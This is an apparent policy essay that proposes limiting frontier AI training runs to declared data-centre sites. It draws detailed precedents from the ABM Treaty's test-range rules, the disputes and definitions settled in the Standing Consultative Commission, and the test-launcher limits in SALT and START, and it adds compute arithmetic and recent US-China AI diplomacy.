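# Missile Test Ranges as a Model for Confining Frontier AI Training to Declared Sites

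## The treaties, the technology and the proposal

A declared-site rule for AI would restrict developers' largest training runs to data centres on an agreed list. After training, a model's owner could run it anywhere. The idea comes from Cold War arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other to test missiles and missile defences at known ranges and set separate limits on the weapons they fielded.

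The treaties restricted fielded weapons more tightly than testing at the ranges, whereas a declared-site rule would tightly restrict training and leave finished models unrestricted. The proposal therefore borrows just the narrower idea that a state may do a certain kind of work only in places its rival knows about.

### Missile defence and the reasons for limiting it

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to destroy the warhead of a long-range missile before it lands. Radars detect and track the incoming warhead, and a launcher fires an interceptor missile to meet it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so the defender has minutes to do this. The interceptors of the early 1970s carried nuclear warheads because their guidance was not accurate enough for anything smaller to work.

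Both governments relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a nuclear attack. If one side could strike first and then shoot down most of the other's surviving missiles, that threat would be weaker, and the other side would have an obvious reason to build more missiles. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* describes roughly this bargain, in which each country accepted defences too small to cover its territory and so left the other able to retaliate.

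The bargain took five years to reach. According to the security organisation NTI's treaty history, the United States proposed strict limits on ABM systems in 1967, and the Soviet Union replied that talks should also cover offensive arms. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. In 1970 the United States offered to confine defences to the two capitals. The Soviet Union accepted, but the United States then tried to backtrack and asked for more sites.

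The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two deployment areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, and each could hold no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which it took out of active service in 1976. Article IV exempted components at agreed test ranges from the deployment limits.

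### Why missiles need flight tests

Engineers can fire a rocket motor on a stand, shake a guidance unit on a table and simulate the rest. Only a flight combines the separation of the stages, the vibration, the heat of re-entry at several kilometres per second, and the small guidance errors that add up over thousands of kilometres. Interception is harder, because if an interceptor and its target close at ten kilometres per second, a timing error of one millisecond puts the interceptor ten metres off.

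A single success does not prove much either. If a missile works with probability *p* on each flight, the chance that it succeeds in *n* flights in a row is *p* to the power *n*. A missile that works 74 per cent of the time has a 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of ten clean flights. So ten successes out of ten cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, a missile that fails one time in four. Ruling out a failure rate above one in twenty with the same confidence takes 59 clean flights. Militaries do not run that many for every design. They fill the gap with ground tests and experience of similar missiles, but they still need some flights.

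A limit on flight testing slows a weapon's development, and governments notice the constraint. When President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, he said, according to NTI, that withdrawal would free the country to do the research and testing needed to find out whether a workable defence was possible. Testing was only part of the motive, since Bush had already said in August that building a national missile defence would mean getting rid of the treaty.

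### Watching from outside

Flight tests are also hard to hide. Satellites can see the heat of a launch, radars can follow the missile, and a rival's antennas can pick up the measurements that the missile normally radios to its engineers during a test. Arms controllers use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, radars and other sensors that a state uses on its own to check another state's compliance from outside. The 1972 agreements provided for no inspectors on the ground, so verification depended entirely on these sensors. Article XII of the ABM Treaty barred each party from interfering with the other's national technical means and from using deliberate concealment to defeat them.

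Sensor data can be ambiguous, so the parties needed somewhere to discuss it. They set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body that met in private to consider questions of compliance, ambiguous situations, procedures for dismantling equipment and proposals to amend the treaty. If either side developed ABM systems based on "other physical principles", the two were also to discuss limits on them in the commission. The negotiators knew that the technology would change in ways their definitions did not cover, a problem that anyone drafting rules for AI will recognise, and they agreed in advance where to discuss those changes.

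### From SALT to the end of New START

Five agreements matter for the test-range precedent, and none of them is now in force.

| Agreement | Signed | Entered into force | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | October 1972 | Ended June 2002, after US withdrawal |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | October 1972 | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| SALT II | June 1979 | Never | Expired 1985 |
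| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | Expired December 2009 |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | Expired 5 February 2026 |

The Interim Agreement, the offensive half of the 1972 package, limited the number of missile launchers. According to Global Zero's *From SALT to START*, both sides said they would keep honouring it while they negotiated SALT II, which was meant to be a longer-lasting and more complete replacement. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, moved from limiting growth to requiring cuts. New START replaced it, and Good Authority's *Good to Know* gives its central limits for each side as 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers in all, and 1,550 warheads.

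New START had been failing for some time before it lapsed. Presidents Biden and Putin extended it for five years in early February 2021, days before it would have expired. In early 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). In September 2025, he proposed that both countries keep to the central limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had not formally answered by the day the treaty expired. It also reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then told the Russian parliament that Moscow would observe the limits, without a treaty, for as long as the United States did.

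Nothing firmer has followed. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration gave no time frame, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that by December the United States was still not negotiating arms control with Russia or China.

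An agreement on AI training would need China, which was party to none of the five agreements. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in February that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage", as Liang reported. China argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It could not say the same of its AI industry, so it would not necessarily refuse to negotiate over data centres too. But because it has refused nuclear talks, negotiators would have to build, almost from nothing, the habits that American and Soviet officials developed over decades of declarations and private meetings.

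### Training, inference and how to count them

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. At the start of training, the parameters are close to random and the output is noise. A training run improves the parameters by repeating one cycle, often hundreds of thousands of times.

1. In the forward pass, the computer feeds a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). A formula then scores how wrong the predictions were.
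2. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the same calculation and finds, for every parameter, how a small change in it would alter the error. The resulting list of sensitivities is the gradient.
3. In the parameter update, the computer shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version, the new value is the old value minus a small constant times the gradient.

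Inference uses only the forward pass. The model reads a prompt, predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats, without changing its parameters. The same chips can run training or inference, so a rule that treats the two differently needs a way to check which one a data center is running.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and the backward pass about twice as much, so training costs about 6. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

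6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10¹³ tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Computing capacity is a rate, and a convenient unit for it is the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A newer chip that works twice as fast counts as two. Training keeps chips busy only part of the time. At 40 per cent of the rated speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day and would finish this run in about seventeen and a half days. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, it would take nearly six months.

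Inference on the same model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴. One H100 at full speed can do that in a fifth of a second, and it is one thirty-billionth of the computation in the training run. But a service with a billion users would use as much computation as the whole run after giving each user thirty answers. The total amount of computation at a site is therefore not enough to tell whether anyone is training there.

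Computation is the part of AI development that a foreign government has the best chance of monitoring. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that large-scale development needs many chips, which sit in large data centres and cannot be copied the way data and algorithms can. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. The board also lists the allocation of computing resources to training or inference among the things outsiders could verify today or in the near future. A declared-site rule depends on that claim more than on any other, but the brief offers no measurement to support it. The board is more cautious about checks between rival states. It reports expert estimates for verification hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

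### Where the governments stand

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not where it may be trained. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held a first AI dialogue in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that, after President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a further AI dialogue in November.

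The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI, and described their purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. It is therefore unclear whether an unusually large training run or the discovery of a hidden data centre should be raised on the channel. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any globalist scheme of control over the technology. A bilateral treaty need not be global governance, but it would still be hard to persuade an official with these views to accept a list of sites open to foreign scrutiny.

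US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meetings that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Trump also said that he and Xi both thought AI guardrails were good, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they disagreed about international rules. The understanding on military decisions covers how armed forces use existing AI systems, and neither government has published a limit on training.

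## Test ranges and the meaning of a test in the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty allowed a state to keep interceptor launchers only in a deployment area or at an agreed test range. Article III set the limits for deployment areas, and Article IV replaced those limits with a single cap on launchers at test ranges. The table gives the terms of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* as the two governments signed it in May 1972, before the 1974 protocol reduced each side's allowance by one deployment area.

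| | Area around the capital | Area around a missile field | Agreed test ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 150 km | Radius of 150 km | No limit |
| Launchers | 100 | 100 | 15 across all of a party's ranges |
| Interceptors | 100 | 100 | No limit |
| Radars | Up to six complexes, each 3 km across | Two large phased-array radars and 18 smaller ones | No limit |

The radar limits took long and technical negotiation. Large radars are slow to build, and a country that already had the right ones could add launchers later. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically instead of turning its antenna, so it can follow many objects at once. The negotiators rated such radars by their "potential", which is mean power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres, and set a threshold of three million. A party could place a phased-array radar that exceeded this threshold only in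 a deployment area or at a test range, unless the radar gave early warning from the edge of the country, tracked objects in space or served as national technical means of verification.

Test ranges needed an exemption because Article II defined ABM components so broadly. A launcher counted whether it was operational, under construction, being tested, under repair or mothballed. Without the exemption in Article IV, even one prototype launcher at a test range would have been an illegal deployment.

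Fifteen ABM test launchers posed little threat to either side's deterrent. According to a Defense Department paper forwarded in *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976), the Soviet Union had 1,618 land-based missile launchers built or under construction when the agreements were signed. Interceptors at the American ranges could have stopped few of those missiles. The cap applied only to ABM launchers, and other agreements covered the launchers each side used to test its offensive missiles.

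The Soviet Union had more than fifteen ABM test launchers in 1972 and dismantled several soon after signing the treaty. In July 1974 the Standing Consultative Commission's detailed procedures for dismantling came into force, and the Soviet Union reported that it had followed them. US intelligence found that several of the launchers did not fully meet the new procedures. The State Department acknowledged, in a report printed with the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), that putting these launchers back into service would have had no strategic significance. The United States still complained because it wanted later notifications to be accurate.

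### An American list and a Soviet reply

Article IV applied to "current or additionally agreed" test ranges, but the treaty did not list them. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records that the US delegation tried to supply a list on 26 April 1972. It named White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific as the American ranges, and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan as the Soviet one. The delegation defined a range as the area in which a party keeps ABM components for testing. It took "additionally agreed" to mean that neither side would put ABM components at any other range until the two governments had agreed to it.

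The Soviet delegation replied nine days later that both sides already understood what a test range was, that the phrase "additionally agreed" was clear enough, and that each could identify the other's current ranges by national means. It neither confirmed nor corrected the American list.

A satellite can photograph a launcher or a large radar, but a photograph cannot show whether the radar's owner regarded the place as an ABM range on the day of signature, and the exemption for "current" ranges depended on that. The view was not always clear, either. In early 1975 the United States protested about Soviet concealment, and one of its several examples was a cover that hid equipment at an ABM test range. The Soviet side denied any violation. According to the paper that Connor forwarded, the United States closed the discussion in April because some of the practices had stopped and the concealment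 no longer seemed to be spreading.

### Kamchatka

The missing list caused trouble within four years. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, on its Pacific coast, where its test-fired intercontinental missiles landed. American analysts identified it as an ABM radar. Kamchatka was not on the American list, and the Soviet Union was already using its one permitted deployment area for Moscow. The radar was therefore an illegal deployment unless the peninsula was a test range, and if the Soviet Union had just made it one, it had done so without the agreement that Washington thought necessary.

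A third possibility was that Kamchatka was already an ABM range when the treaty was signed, because an older type of ABM radar stood there. The State Department acknowledged that this radar and the Soviet refusal to confirm or deny the 1972 list made the case ambiguous. It did not think the new radar mattered strategically, but it wanted to correct the record.

The US commissioner raised the question on 8 December 1975. The Soviets replied on 19 December that a range with instrumentation radars had existed on Kamchatka when the treaty was signed, and that they were prepared to treat it as a current range. The Americans continued the exchange because they wanted the Soviets to acknowledge that Kamchatka was an ABM range, that it and Sary Shagan were the only two in the Soviet Union, and that any new range would require agreement.

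Critics took the radar itself more seriously. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* identifies it as an ABM-X-3 and argues that it helped the Soviet Union gain experience with battle-management radars, which take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence. That argument does not really contradict the State Department's, because one radar in an impact area could not defend the country, but its operators could still learn from it, which is the purpose of a test range.

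The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* (1978), initialled in Geneva on 1 November, settled which test ranges were current: White Sands and Kwajalein for the United States, and Sary Shagan and Kamchatka for the Soviet Union. It also defined an ABM test range as any test range where a party had placed, or was building, at least one ABM launcher or ABM radar for testing, even if the launcher held no missile. A party could test other weapons at the same range without turning them into ABM components, as long as the tests were otherwise consistent with the treaty.

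A party that wanted a new range could now begin building it before notifying the commission. It had to report the location within thirty days of starting construction or assembly on an ABM launcher or on the antenna structures of an ABM radar, and excavation did not count as the start. The other side could ask for clarification, and after that the place would count as an "additionally agreed test range".

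The American reading of 1972 had required agreement before a new range could be established, but the 1978 text did not require the notified party's consent. That party was protected only by a general condition that a new range be consistent with the treaty, above all with the ban on preparing a nationwide defence. The Soviet Union had also changed its position. In 1972 it had said that national means were enough to identify a range, but in 1978 it accepted a duty to report new ones.

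The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) still gave the older reading, that the two governments had to agree on any further range, and cited the 1972 exchange. This may be partly because the commission could not make its proceedings public unless both commissioners consented.

### Air-defence radars at Sary Shagan

The treaty's negotiators worried as much about anti-aircraft weapons as about open violations. The Soviet Union had a very large air-defence network that included the SA-5, a long-range surface-to-air missile. If engineers could upgrade the SA-5 to hit warheads, the Soviet Union would have a nationwide missile defence without having declared a single launcher. Article VI therefore barred each party from giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and from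 testing them in an ABM mode.

Under Article II, a radar or interceptor missile was an ABM component if a party had built and deployed it for an ABM role, or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". Testing a single radar in this way could therefore change the legal status of every other radar of the same model, wherever it stood.

The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode." On 7 April 1972 the US delegation offered its own interpretation, with examples. A launcher would count if it launched an ABM interceptor. A missile would count if it was flown against a target with the trajectory of a strategic missile, alongside a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same range, or to an altitude inconsistent with shooting down aircraft. A radar would count if it measured a target vehicle during re-entry or took measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range. The statement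 exempted radars used for purposes such as range safety or instrumentation. Instrumentation radars record how a weapon performs in a test but play no part in operating it. The statement was unilateral and did not bind the Soviet Union.

In 1973, US sensors detected a new radar signal, similar to that of the SA-5's radar, during Soviet ballistic missile tests. In April 1974 analysts linked the signal to missiles in flight and re-entry. By early 1975 they were reasonably confident that the SA-5 radar was tracking the missiles, and in February the United States asked about it in the commission. The missiles' warheads were falling towards the ABM range at Sary Shagan.

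In the session that ran from March to May, the Soviet commissioner replied that no Soviet air-defence radar had been tested in an ABM mode and that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for instrumentation. The second point relied on the exemption that the Americans themselves had written. Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner at the time, later told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the unilateral statement "may have hurt us". He ranked the case as the most important of the eight that Washington had raised.

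American officials could not establish what the radar was for. It might have been measuring the missiles' flight precisely, as the Soviet side suggested, or collecting data for a new ABM system or for a weapon that could shoot at both aircraft and missiles. The tests might also have been an early step in upgrading the SA-5 itself. The State Department pointed out that an upgrade would have required many more tests of a very different kind, and visible changes to the rest of the system, and that neither had followed.

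Photographs did not settle the question either. The CIA's *Square Pair Radars at Sary-Shagan R&D Radar Facility 3, USSR* describes two SA-5 radars on concrete pads between two facilities connected with ABM work, a location that looked suspicious. But the analysts could see no modifications to the radars, and the antennas for sending guidance commands did not appear to be attached. The radars also faced the support buildings and could not have worked effectively without being turned round.

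The dispute ended because the signals stopped. US sensors detected none during missile tests after late February 1975. In April the Americans said they assumed both sides now agreed that using an operational air-defence radar in this way would be inconsistent with Article VI, and that they were willing to consider the matter closed. The Soviet side said it was settled. Neither government had conceded anything about what had happened, and they still had not agreed on what the phrase meant.

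### The 1978 definition

The commission defined testing "in an ABM mode" in the same Agreed Statement that dealt with Kamchatka. The term meant testing whether an ABM system or component could counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight. A target missile counted as strategic if the relevant part of its path resembled a strategic missile's. The statement then listed the events that would count as testing each component in an ABM mode.

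- An interceptor missile qualified if an ABM radar guided it in an attempt to intercept a strategic missile. It also qualified, with no target at all, if it left an ABM launcher and an ABM radar guided it.
- A launcher qualified if it launched an ABM interceptor.
- A radar qualified if it tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it, or if it tracked and guided an interceptor without a target. It also qualified if it tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor.

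An attempted interception counted as a test whether or not the interceptor hit anything. This helped the monitoring side, which could observe an attempt more easily than judge its result.

The list differs from the American one of 1972 in ways that favoured air defence. High altitude was no longer a criterion. *Soviet SALT Cheating* charges that the Soviet Union repeatedly tested anti-aircraft missiles in an ABM mode above 100,000 feet. Such flights might have met the American criterion of 1972, but their altitude alone would not have made them ABM tests under the 1978 text. (The State Department said in July 1979 that it had seen no air-defence missile tested against a strategic ballistic missile.) A radar that only measured a warhead during re-entry no longer qualified either. There had to be an interceptor in the air, or at least an ABM radar guiding one.

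The definition is also partly circular. A missile becomes an ABM interceptor by flying under the guidance of an ABM radar, and a radar becomes an ABM radar by guiding an ABM interceptor. Read literally, the definition would not cover an air-defence missile fired at a strategic warhead under the guidance of its own air-defence radar, because neither the missile nor the radar was an ABM component to begin with. The drafters seem to have seen this difficulty, because they instructed the parties to apply the list with Article VI in mind, which forbade giving air-defence equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles. An objection under Article VI would have had to show what the equipment was capable of, which is harder than showing that an event occurred.

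They also deliberately left open how the term would apply to interceptors that could find their targets without an ABM radar. If either side built such interceptors, the commission would have to discuss the question. The United States tested something close to one on 10 June 1984, in the Homing Overlay Experiment. A modified Minuteman missile carried a non-explosive warhead that steered itself to its target with an infrared sensor and an on-board computer. Critics said the sensor was a substitute for an ABM radar. The Heritage Foundation, which supported President Reagan's missile-defence programme, replied that the treaty restricted such substitutes only when a party wanted to deploy them.

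The definition did not apply to radars used for early warning, space tracking or national technical means of verification, although all of these routinely track strategic missiles. The Soviet Union had already raised a related concern in 1975, when it suggested that a large phased-array radar under construction on Shemya Island, at the far end of the Aleutians, was an ABM radar in a prohibited location. The United States replied that the radar was for verification, space tracking and early warning, and believed that this had resolved the concern.

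Instrumentation radars were also exempt, but the exemption now covered only radars "constructed and used only" for instrumentation, a stricter condition than in 1972. An SA-5 radar could not meet this condition because the Soviet Union had built it to guide anti-aircraft missiles, so the Soviets could no longer rely on the argument they had made in 1975.

The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on where true instrumentation radars could stand. Buchheim recorded the understanding in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) on the day the two commissioners initialled the main text. Phased-array radars with a potential above three million could stand only at agreed test ranges. Weaker phased-array radars that measured strategic missiles could also stand where test missiles came down. Weaker phased-array radars that did not measure them, and all other types of radar, could stand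 anywhere. Buchheim added that a radar did not "track" a missile just because the missile passed through its field of view while the radar was doing something else.

Graybeal told the senators in 1979 that numerical limits on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant could invite the other side to design around them, and that general language often left more room to challenge suspicious behaviour. He also thought that clear, shared definitions were essential to avoid misunderstandings, and he did not claim that the two aims were easy to reconcile. The SA-5 case gives some support to both views. The Americans were able to complain in 1975 because the phrase was vague, and their complaint may have stopped the tests, but they had no agreed standard for proving a violation.

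### Keeping air defence out of ABM tests

The new definition did not cover a lone air-defence radar tracking a falling warhead, so the commission dealt with that case through rules on conduct at the ranges. The two sides agreed not to use air-defence radars to measure strategic missiles there, and not to test air-defence and ABM components at the same time when both were at the same range. Air-defence radars could still protect the range against aircraft at all times.

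That last permission left a loophole, because an observer who picks up the signal of an air-defence radar during an ABM test cannot easily tell whether the crew is testing the radar or guarding the range. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding*, signed on 6 June 1985, narrowed the loophole by barring both sides from launching a strategic missile towards a range, or an ABM interceptor from it, while air-defence components there were operating. This turned the ban on simultaneous testing into a ban on simultaneous operation, which a rival could check by comparing the times of two signals, without knowing what anyone intended.

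The one exception was that the crew could switch on the air defences if a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared during a launch. The party then had to notify the other side and describe the circumstances as soon as possible, and within thirty days. If necessary, it could add information voluntarily or hold consultations in the commission. The stated purpose of the Common Understanding is to prevent ambiguous situations at the ranges, and the text mentions no particular incident.

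The two governments reached this rule twelve years after the first suspicious signals. By then they had largely given up trying to decide what an air-defence radar was doing during a missile test, and had agreed to keep it switched off.

### How the rules applied to particular radars

In one hypothetical case, the Soviet Union has air-defence radars of a single model at 200 sites around its cities. It sets up another at Sary Shagan, where it tracks a strategic missile used as a target while an ABM radar beside it guides an interceptor. Even if the interceptor misses, the air-defence radar has been tested in an ABM mode, because it tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. The test breaks Article VI. It also means that the 200 radars around the cities are now of a type tested in an ABM mode. The 1978 text treated the deployment of such radars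 outside the permitted places, for any function, as inconsistent with the ban on preparing a nationwide defence. Neither problem would arise if an early-warning radar had tracked the missile instead.

Suppose that the radar at Sary Shagan tracks a falling warhead with no interceptor or ABM radar operating, which is roughly what the Americans believed they had detected in 1974. Under their 1972 criteria, the radar would have counted as tested in an ABM mode unless the instrumentation exemption applied, but under the 1978 definition it would not. The Soviet Union would still have broken the rule against using air-defence radars to measure strategic missiles, and after June 1985 merely having the radar on during the launch would have been a violation. But the 200 radars at the cities would keep their status as air-defence radars unless the United States could show that they had acquired a real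 capability against missiles.

The last case is a phased-array radar that a state builds purely to measure its own test missiles, at the place where they land. It has a mean power of 100,000 watts and an antenna of 50 square metres:

100,000 watts × 50 square metres = 5,000,000

The radar is exempt from the definition because it is used only for instrumentation, but its location breaks the treaty. A phased-array instrumentation radar with a potential above three million must be at an agreed test range, and this impact area does not qualify because it has no ABM components. The state could make the site lawful by halving the radar's power, which would lower its potential to 2.5 million. Or it could keep the radar at full power by placing an ABM launcher there for testing and notifying the commission within thirty days. The site would then become an agreed range, and the launcher would count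 toward the limit of fifteen. A rival could measure the antenna from photographs but would have to estimate the power from the radar's signals, so it might struggle to tell whether a radar close to the limit complied.

### Tests in deployment areas, and tests forbidden everywhere

The Standing Consultative Commission wrote in 1978 that ABM testing could take place at test ranges or in a deployment area. The Soviet Union could therefore have tested interceptors from its launchers around Moscow, and the United States from its site near Grand Forks, as long as they kept to the numbers in Article III. The Soviet Union had developed the Moscow system at Sary Shagan, where it began testing the trial version in 1967, according to Air Power Australia. Still, an agreement that allowed large AI training runs only at declared sites would be stricter on this point than the ABM Treaty, which let its parties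 test where they kept working defences.

Article V of the ABM Treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. It also banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time and equipment for reloading them rapidly. An agreed statement extended the ban to interceptors with several independently guided warheads. These bans applied even at test ranges, because Article IV lifted only the limits in Article III.

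The word "mobile" needed interpretation. In 1971 the United States said that the ban on mobile components would rule out any launcher or radar that was not of a permanent, fixed type, and in April 1972 the Soviet delegation said that there was a general common understanding on the matter. Later in the decade the Soviet Union was testing a system whose radars could be built much faster than earlier ones. Crews could erect one type in months and place another on a prepared concrete foundation. Melvin Laird, a former US defence secretary, publicly accused Moscow of testing a mobile ABM radar. The State Department disagreed. It estimated that a complete site would take about six months to build and a nationwide system some years, and concluded that the equipment was not mobile because nobody could readily move or hide it.

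The word "develop" was even harder to define, because development starts on paper. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban took effect when field testing began on a prototype or a "breadboard model", a rough working assembly of the parts. Laboratory work before that point was allowed. This distinction was practical because a rival could observe field tests with its sensors but could see very little of the work done in a laboratory.

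The Heritage Foundation argued in 1985 for a looser reading. It held that Article V covered only interceptors, launchers and radars, the components listed in Article II, so the United States could develop and test lasers or particle beams in space. The text of Article II makes this hard to accept, because it defines an ABM system by its purpose of countering strategic missiles in flight and says that such a system "currently" consists of those three components. Smith had told the Senate that research and development on laser defences could go ahead, but that exchange did not cover where the lasers would be based. On the narrower reading, a party could test a laser defence from a fixed site on land but not in orbit.

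## Test launchers and test ranges in SALT and START

An intercontinental missile can by definition fly more than 5,500 kilometres, so one at a test range can reach the other side's cities about as easily as one at an operational base. Its owner would have to replace the dummy warhead with a nuclear one but would barely have to change the silo. The fifteen interceptor launchers that the ABM Treaty allowed at test ranges posed no comparable threat.

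The offensive treaties of SALT and START I left test launchers out of their main limits but restricted them separately. If they had counted test launchers with the others, each side would have had to give up an operational launcher for every one it kept for tests. Without any restriction, a state could have built extra missiles at its test ranges and held them ready for a breakout, a sudden move to a larger force before its rival could respond.

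### The SALT rules

The Interim Agreement of 1972 barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Under an attached understanding, neither side would significantly increase its number of test and training launchers, and any launcher it built or converted at a test range would be for testing or training only. The understanding did not specify how large an increase would be significant, and it did not confine test and training launchers to the ranges. The US Secretary of State wrote to the President in June 1972 that they could "be constructed at operational sites", as the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) points out.

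That reading made it harder for the United States to object when it found about 150 new silos at Soviet missile fields in 1973. The silos had launcher-type suspension equipment and doors that could be blown away, but the Soviet Union said they were launch control facilities for testing and training. Washington accepted in early 1977 that the Soviets were using them for launch control. The Heritage Foundation also doubted that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles, though it worried that the silos could serve as either launchers or control facilities. If the understanding had confined testing and training to the ranges, the Soviets could not have used training to explain a new silo in a missile field.

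SALT II defined a significant increase in test and training launchers as 15 per cent or more. Under the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, a side with twenty could have added two, but not three. The same limit applied separately to test launchers for heavy missiles, the largest class. The treaty's shared data base had no category for test launchers, so each side would probably have had to work out the other's starting number itself.

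Article VII of SALT II exempted launchers "used only for testing or training" from the overall ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Neither side could convert these launchers into operational ones. Any replacement for a launcher at a test range also had to be located at a test range, but this rule did not cover every training launcher elsewhere.

SALT II also named the test ranges, which the ABM Treaty had not done seven years earlier. The American ranges were at Cape Canaveral, Florida, and near Santa Maria, California, at what is now Vandenberg. The Soviet ranges were at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and Plesetsk, in northern Russia. Each side agreed to notify the Standing Consultative Commission of any other range it used to test intercontinental missiles.

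### Eighteen silos at Tyuratam

Eighteen launchers at Tyuratam did not fit the exemption. They were for fractional orbital missiles, which put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completes an orbit. Such a missile can approach from almost any direction, so the Soviet Union could have attacked the United States from the south and avoided the radars that faced north.

SALT II banned these orbital missiles and set rules for their eighteen silos. The Soviet Union was to dismantle or destroy twelve of the silos, starting when the treaty entered into force and finishing within eight months, and could not replace them. It could convert the other six to test missiles that it was modernising, but only after removing and destroying the orbital missiles. Until then, its crews could do only normal maintenance. After conversion, the six would come under the ordinary rules for test launchers,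 and their external design would have to show whether they were for missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

SALT II never entered into force, so the eight-month period never began. But the negotiators had plainly considered which missile a silo held, as well as its location at a test range, when deciding whether it was a test silo.

### START I: caps and distances

Under SALT II, a launcher's status depended on its use, but START I made it depend mainly on location. Satellite photographs can show where a silo is but not what its owner intends to do with it. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions*, a test launcher under START I was a launcher within a test range, and a test range was a designated area of land, other than a missile base, from which a party launched missiles.

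The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* gives these limits for each side:

| | First seven years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test launchers | 25 | 20 |
| Mobile test launchers | 20 | 20 |
| All test launchers | 45 | 40 |
| Missiles at test ranges | 35 | 25 |

The cap on missiles did more to prevent a breakout than the cap on launchers, because a silo is not a threat without a missile. START I allowed no missile to carry more than ten warheads, so the 25 missiles under the cap could have added at most 250 warheads to a permitted force of 6,000, or about 4 per cent. The true maximum was somewhat higher because the cap excluded most obsolete types. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, which reproduces the US government's commentary, explains that missiles at ranges could have reinforced the deployed force, and that the treaty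 limited them to numbers suitable for testing.

START I also required test ranges to be at least 100 kilometres from any base for silo or rail-mobile missiles and from any area where road-mobile missiles were deployed. Ranges were one of the few places where a state could lawfully keep spare missiles, and it might have used those spares to reload its silos after firing. The US commentary explains that, without this distance, the limits on spare missiles at bases would have been much less useful. Training facilities had to be the same distance from a range, because each side could keep 40 mobile launchers at such facilities and might have driven them to the range to collect missiles. The treaty exempted the existing training facility at Plesetsk.

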